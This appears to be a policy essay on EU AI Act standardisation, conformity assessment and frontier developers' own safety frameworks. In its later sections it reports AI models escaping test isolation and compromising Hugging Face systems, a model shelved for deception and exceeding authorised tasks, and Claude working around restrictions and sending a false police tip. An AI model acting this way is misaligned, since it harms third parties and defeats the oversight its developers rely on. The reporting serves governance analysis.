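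EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity mainly with Article 17, which covers how the firm organises its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that "this standard changes everything". The requirements for the tool itself are in Articles 9 to 15, and for those the firm has to wait for other standards. A quality management system under Article 17 must include the risk management system that Article 9 requires, but the standard for risk management is still a draft. A company that adopts EN 18286 now has to build its risk management system without a finished standard and may have to rebuild it later.

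The Act also does not require anyone outside the provider to check the hiring system before sale. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, involves an outside auditor.

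Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are an exception. Their providers must normally use a notified body, but may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Finishing the standards will therefore reduce the number of outside checks of these systems. This is reasonable if the standards are precise enough that a company can't easily misjudge its own product, but if they leave the important choices to the provider, the public loses an independent check with little to replace it.

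This arrangement should appeal to people who believe that good practice under self-regulation is enough. It differs from self-regulation mainly because authorities can later demand the documentation, order a product off the market and impose fines, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. How credible that threat is depends on how competent the authorities are, and several countries were late in setting theirs up. Factories in Gujarat, for comparison, cut their pollution mainly where they expected the regulator to act.

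### The unfinished drafts

EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Portail Qualité, an official Luxembourg website, lists most of the drafts in this table.

| Subject | Document | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In public enquiry |
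| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Data quality, robustness, conformity assessment | Various drafts | In development |

JTC 21 has finished some documents that companies need less urgently, including a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI. It is also preparing a technical report to explain how all the standards for the Act fit together. Such an overview could have helped the people who wrote the drafts that the Commission criticised in February 2025.

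The risk management draft shows how tight the new schedule is. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May. In Germany, the public could comment on it from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN (2026). The committee still has to process the result of the enquiry, and the Commission then has to assess the standard. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption. If the risk management standard came out in February 2027 and the Commission needed the same time, the citation would follow in May, about seven months before the hiring firm has to comply.

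Companies could expect roughly that much time under the old timetable, and they told Kilian, Jäck and Ebel it was too short. To have a full 12 months to prepare, the hiring firm would have needed the finished standards by 2 December 2026. A firm can start from the drafts, and many surely will, but large companies with people on the committee have an advantage because they know which passages are likely to change.

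None of the documents in the table is specifically about AI agents. The process standards should still be usable for them, since a company can manage the quality of an agent much as it manages that of a ranking tool. Logging, human oversight and cybersecurity are also central concerns for software that acts on its own, but it is difficult to decide what to test.

Suppose the hiring firm replaces its tool with an agent that searches for candidates, calls a separate ranking model, and writes to the people it has chosen. Each part might pass its own test while the agent still puts candidates over 50 at a clear disadvantage, because the search and the ranking each slightly favour younger people. If each step gives older candidates 90% of the chance that younger ones have, the two steps together give them 81%. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification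 treat such combinations as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A standard for accuracy or bias would have to do the same, and a test method for computer vision would be of no use here.

The agent probably also relies on a general-purpose model from another company. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for such models and had referred developers to a code of practice. The hiring firm is therefore responsible for a system whose most important component has no harmonised standard.

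### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers on standards committees have long experience with health and safety, but fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, are newer to them. The Commission acknowledges in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that these are the first harmonised standards to address fundamental rights explicitly.

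In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret such rights. A committee can gain expertise by inviting lawyers and equality bodies, as JTC 21 has done, but this doesn't give it legitimacy, because the lawyers are unelected too. Anjinho made a similar point in her letter to the Commission, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems.

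The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, leaves open the hardest of these choices, which is how much risk other people must accept. DIN explains that providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". DIN also states that the document is not for managing the risks that organisations themselves face, which resolves the Commission's disagreement with ISO about whose risk matters.

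Suppose 20,000 qualified older applicants go through the ranking tool each year, and it shortlists 1,700 of them, or 8.5%. It shortlists 10% of equally qualified younger applicants. At that rate, 2,000 of the older applicants would have been shortlisted. The hiring firm could borrow the four-fifths rule, which American agencies use as a rough first test for discrimination in hiring, and accept any group's rate that is at least 80% of the highest group's. The older applicants' rate is 85% of the younger applicants', so the tool passes. A more careful rival might require 95% and withdraw an identical tool. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone can calculate the result, and it is hard to see how an assessor could fault either company under the draft as DIN describes it.

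Under this draft, the provider will decide how much discrimination is acceptable, so the common fear that engineers will decide seems misplaced. The provider has more to gain from a lenient answer than the engineers do. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, the provider's choice will carry a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees will have to prove that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Discrimination law limits this choice, but courts usually apply it to individual cases after the harm is done.

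In the committee's defence, no single limit on the gap between groups would suit every use the standard has to cover, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. As with differential privacy, the committee could standardise how the gap is measured and leave legislators or regulators to set limits for particular uses. The separate draft on bias, which covers concepts, measures and requirements, might provide such a measure.

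### Who sits on the committee

If a committee does make choices about rights, it matters who its members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, found that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of these corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society accounted for 9% of the members.

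The Commission cites a different figure, from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to working group members in March 2025. It says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

These findings may be more compatible than they seem, depending largely on how the consultants were classified. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count described themselves as independents, the share of industry would fall from 55% to 38%, and the other groups would have a clear majority. The Commission's reply doesn't explain how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many members answered it, and outsiders can't check because the results are on an internal platform of CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients,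 since a consultant may well be independent but may also be working for a company with a strong interest in the text.

The number of experts is also only a rough guide to influence. National bodies decide the outcome of an enquiry, so experts have influence mainly through drafting, where one person with time to write text for every meeting can achieve more than five who only attend. A large company can pay someone to do that. The Annex III organisations depend heavily on EU grants, which on average provide €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for their work on all standards, not only those on AI. According to the Commission, such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

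Groups representing smaller firms and workers do hold some important positions, however. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. Other participants include Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and 5Rights, a children's rights organisation.

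The Commission defends a central role for industry because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical expertise, and because companies are the main users of those specifications. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but they could still do so if the identities of their representatives were published.

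### Public law from a private committee

In 2016 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body has written it, which is a reason not to treat membership lists and minutes as a private matter. The case arose from a dispute between an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, and a quarry company whose crushed stone had swelled under a new building and cracked it. To decide whether the stone was defective, the Irish courts needed to know what a harmonised standard for such material meant. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. It also described the Commission's role as including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

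In March 2024 the court also ruled that people's interest in knowing the law outweighs the commercial interests of standards bodies, which make money from selling standards. The Commission had refused, in order to protect those interests, to give two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, so a rejected job applicant should now be able to ask it for EN 18286.

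The Commission maintains that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission has cited the finished standard, and that drafts, agendas and minutes therefore remain confidential. The text is final by then. The code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers unless the information is in the official minutes or the person has agreed. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it did not have them, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but the drafters have made most of the choices by then.

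Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them, which she found hard to reconcile with the two judgments. In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the results, but insisted that it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law but do not vote or draft text.

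In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants. Both sides could therefore claim that the law was compatible with their position.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, had reviewed the standards meaningfully, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later she publicised the outcome in the European Ombudsman's *Commission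 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a headline that sounds more critical than the decision was. The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and the drafts in question may be finished before it acts on them.

### If a standard is late or inadequate

Instead of waiting for the committee, the Commission can, under certain conditions, adopt "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. One condition is that the standards bodies have delivered late or that their standards do not adequately protect fundamental rights. Common specifications would partly answer the objection about legitimacy, because the Commission is accountable to Parliament and representatives of the member states would vote on the text.

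In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to use this power, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It said it preferred standards that reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies understand what is expected of them, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission also has a practical reason for caution, since it would need much the same experts as JTC 21 and would have no better method for measuring robustness. But it would have more authority than a standards committee to set a limit on unequal treatment in hiring.

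Even after a standard is cited, any member state or the European Parliament can object that it fails to satisfy the legal requirements, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If the Commission withdrew it, a company that relied on the standard would lose its presumption of conformity from then on and would have to show compliance another way.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the new regulation should make standardisation faster and give smaller companies more representation. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and the hiring firm has to comply with the AI Act from December 2027.

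## Frontier developers' own safety rules as an alternative to standards

None of these European standards cover the general-purpose model inside the hiring firm's agent. The model's developer decides, under its own rules, whether the model is safe enough to release. People who think good practice under self-regulation is enough consider this normal, since most software, such as spreadsheets and phone apps, reaches users without product certification.

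### The case for trusting developers

Software firms have practices that catch many faults without an outside assessor. A second engineer reviews each change, and automated tests run on every version. The firm then releases the new version to a small share of users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and a new version gives one in 1,000 of them a badly wrong answer. A full release would affect 10,000 people. If the firm starts with 1% of users and withdraws the version when complaints arrive, about 100 people get the wrong answer. A standards committee probably would not have anticipated the fault, but the firm may correct it the same day.

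Developers can improve their own safety rules much faster than a committee can write a standard. They know their systems best because they have seen the training data, the failed experiments and the unpublished test results. They also lose customers and face lawsuits when they make mistakes.

Firms that regulate themselves can use published methods instead of inventing their own. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (version 1.1, 2022) collects practices that good developers already followed. It covers preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. To respond to vulnerabilities, a developer should give outsiders a way to report flaws, fix the reported flaws, and look for the root cause so that the same kind of flaw doesn't return. NIST describes the intended results and lets developers choose the tools.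 In 2024 it added a companion document for generative AI that covers topics such as tampered training data and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In 2022, the US government began asking its software suppliers to follow the framework, and it accepted a signed statement from the supplier as evidence. The framework also covers only security, while the case for self-regulation is broader. A firm could follow every practice in the framework and still sell a ranking tool that discriminates.

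### Where the comparison with ordinary software fails

The argument depends on three assumptions that are roughly true of a spreadsheet program: developers can repair faults after release, the harm falls on them or their customers, and outsiders can tell a good product from a bad one.

A company can change or withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can go on using the faulty version. A patch also can't undo harm that has already happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most capable models, tracks a capability most closely only if, among other criteria, the harm it could cause would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. OpenAI therefore wrote these rules for cases in which "release and patch" does not work.

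The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, such as job applicants rejected by a ranking tool. In 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. A staged release could not have limited this damage, because it happened during testing.

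Courts can make a developer pay for harm to others, but only up to what it owns. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Few companies could pay that much, so the threat of lawsuits deters developers less than the size of the harm would justify.

Outsiders have the most trouble judging rare dangers. Customers soon notice if an assistant writes bad code, and they can switch to another. But suppose one developer runs a 1% risk of a catastrophe each year and a more careful rival runs a 0.1% risk. After five years, the first has a 95% chance of a clean record and the second a 99.5% chance, so customers would most likely see no difference between them.

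Good software practice therefore works reasonably well for faults that users notice and developers can reverse, but poorly for rare and severe harm to third parties. The largest developers have in effect conceded this by writing a second set of rules.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published set of rules for testing its most capable models and acting on dangerous results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI model evaluator METR, counts twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing them.

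For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI first defines a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI then tests each new frontier model, starting with automated tests. A score fixed in advance indicates that the model may have reached the threshold. The tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because somebody may later get more out of the same model with better tools.

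The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the results. It can ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial, before it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the model has, OpenAI must add safeguards before release. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or give access only to people it trusts. The group judges whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

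A higher level, "Critical", covers unprecedented dangers. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during the model's development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

These steps resemble those of functional safety. But a SIL 3 function has a maximum failure rate, while "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical limit, and no outside assessor has to agree that it has been met.

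### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also combine thresholds, tests and safeguards. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, AI that evades oversight |
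| When AI speeds up AI research too much | Progress at twice the normal rate, observed or expected | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| What the company must then do | Tighten security, log all critical AI development, publish reports on the risks | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Secure the weights, and reduce the risk before release or high-risk internal use |
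| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits important information | If OpenAI thinks it warranted, and if it is available and feasible | Where appropriate |
| Allowance for rivals | Does not commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them, but must stay more protective than the rival | May take rivals' models into account when judging the added risk |

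The research thresholds matter because AI that speeds up its own development could bring on all the other dangers sooner. Suppose a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024 and takes 10 now with AI assistance. Anthropic's threshold is met if automation is a plausible reason for the doubling in speed and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. OpenAI's Critical threshold would require four weeks, so on speed alone it is still far away. Google DeepMind has to decide whether a halving of the time is "substantial". The three companies could honestly report different results from the same facts. OpenAI's threshold triggers the most drastic response of the three, but it also requires the most acceleration.

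Anthropic at least explains what it means by twice the rate of progress. If the computing power and the efficiency of the methods used to train AI together grow ninefold in a normal year, twice the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (nine times nine). Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps with weapons. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with a world in which the best AI models date from 2023. None of them specifies how much help is too much. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 15% complete it with a new model, one developer could call the difference meaningful and another small.

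Developers' safety rules also differ in which dangers they cover. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind has a provisional threshold for manipulation. A buyer who reads that no model crossed a threshold would therefore have to check which thresholds the developer has.

Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

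The objection that AI is too immature to standardise therefore also applies to the developers' own rules, since the companies can't reliably measure a danger if nobody knows how. They can correct their mistakes faster than a standards committee can, which is an advantage, but until they do, outsiders have no criterion to hold them to.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four of its own since May 2024. Some of these revisions show self-regulation working well. Readers of Anthropic's version 3.0 pointed out that its definition of doubled progress was ambiguous, and the company clarified it within six weeks, whereas the standards committee SC 42 had not revised its basic vocabulary in four years. Another update let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that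 oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Other revisions made the rules easier to meet. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It extended the time limit from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time. Each change may have been sensible, but a supplier under a certification scheme could not have changed the criterion just before its own assessment.

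The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a significant lead, and says it remains free to pause at any time.

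Anthropic explains that if one careful developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is serious, but it counts against relying on self-regulation. Cihon compared this situation to pollution, where somebody has to check all the firms. Anthropic largely agrees and would prefer third parties to oversee all frontier developers. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors might review their safety arguments in the meantime.

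OpenAI had to apply the highest threshold in its safety framework while it was still rewriting the framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Eleven days later it was still working on the update, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI linked its tighter safeguards to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day.

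The threshold led OpenAI to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which a less careful rival would avoid. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, had also decided which safeguards it needed, in less than four weeks. A standards committee could not have acted so quickly, but no independent body had to agree that the safeguards were enough.

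### What the developers did in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Critics of self-regulation often doubt that a company would hold back a product because of its own tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

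In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the first large stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

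Both decisions cost money, and no law or standard required them. They are good evidence that the people who run these tests can influence what their companies do. It is harder to say how much the decisions improved safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The "company standard" applied to GPT-6.1 Astra is useful to outsiders only if they know the test and the pass mark, because otherwise they can't tell whether a rival's model would have failed too.

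In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. In a separate report that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

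METR's figure comes close to Anthropic's research threshold, but it covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns progress in AI capabilities as a whole. A few days later, Anthropic (November 2026) stated in its amended filing for a stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

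METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, found a fault in Anthropic's account within about three months, much as the engineers in Gujarat found faults in the auditors' readings. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and certification bodies also keep their audit reports confidential. However, the public can check that an accreditation body has examined a certifier, whereas Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing frontier risk reports.

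Anthropic also reported failures closer to everyday use in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The report describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

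In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the incident took two months to come to light. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

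The false tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. But the case for self-regulation depends on developers monitoring their models, and Anthropic, which had a published frontier safety policy and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, did not notice for weeks what its model was doing. The safety policy would not have helped, because it deals with catastrophes. Anthropic did publish the findings itself, and outsiders would have had trouble compiling them.

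### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, falls between company rules and a technical standard. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants commented, including AI developers, academics and civil society groups. The work took a little over nine months, about as long as the ballots and comment round alone take for an ISO standard. The drafters still finished more than two months after the AI Act's deadline.

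The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". A company that signs this chapter has to write a safety framework and assess its models for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, protect its models against misuse and theft, and report to the Commission's AI Office. It must normally also have outside evaluators test each model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

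Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The period starts when the company learns of the incident, so the deadline would not have made Anthropic discover the false tip any sooner.

The code gives all signatories the same list of tasks, which makes their frameworks easier to compare. But each company chooses its own levels of acceptable risk, as providers do under the draft European standard on risk management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code, sets three levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets none for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against manipulation than testing before release.

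Some of the code's text also needed explaining after publication. One commitment requires companies to allocate responsibility for owning risks, for overseeing them, for support and monitoring, and for providing assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed what this means and added a detailed checklist. A standards committee might have settled such details in the text, but companies would have waited longer for it.

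The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the list. The voluntary code doesn't bind companies that stay out, but the duties in the Act apply to companies that offer their models in the EU, whether or not they signed.

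A developer can use the code to show how it complies with the Act, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models is on the way, since the Commission had not requested one by late October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. GovAI regards companies' earlier voluntary frameworks as a foundation for this law, a similar one in New York and the EU's rules.

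The law also requires each developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but it doesn't name a standard or require the developer to meet one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May partly to comply with this law, OpenAI (2026) says its approach to reducing frontier risks is "informed by" standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk management framework from NIST. It is more definite about information security, where it cites its certification to ISO/IEC 27001. This is probably because certifiers have a standard for auditing a company's information security but none for deciding whether a model gives too much help with a biological weapon.

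OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is separate from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and the two set different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet only the Preparedness Framework contains an explicit instruction to halt development at the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework instead bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

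Anthropic also handles the law's requirements in a separate document. Developers can revise a voluntary policy more freely if it is not also a legal commitment, but a company might then break its best-known safety promise without clearly breaking the law.

### Attempts to draft faster

NIST is trying to speed up formal standards by writing the first draft itself. In its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, staff collect comments from anyone interested, write as complete a draft as they can and offer it to a standards body. The first topics included documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. The idea is plausible because SC 42's data life cycle standard, which had a draft ready at the start, had a far shorter schedule than its data quality standard. But starting with a draft does not shorten the ballots, and national bodies in other countries may want to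 rewrite a text that an American agency prepared.

In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an initiative on AI agents. It covers agents' security, how agents identify themselves and show what they have permission to do, and how agents from different makers work together. Such standards could make self-regulation work better. If the Philadelphia police website could have identified the tip's sender as an agent and traced it to Anthropic, the police might have reported the problem within days.

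Frontier developers say publicly that they want common rules too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and offers its first guidelines for them. OpenAI has also pledged to develop voluntary frontier standards with other laboratories, with or without government support.

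Such a group could agree on test methods quickly, because its members already run the tests. Replacing the three current baselines for biological help with a common one would take little effort and would let outsiders compare the results. Agreeing on a pass mark would be harder, because every member has a product that might fail.
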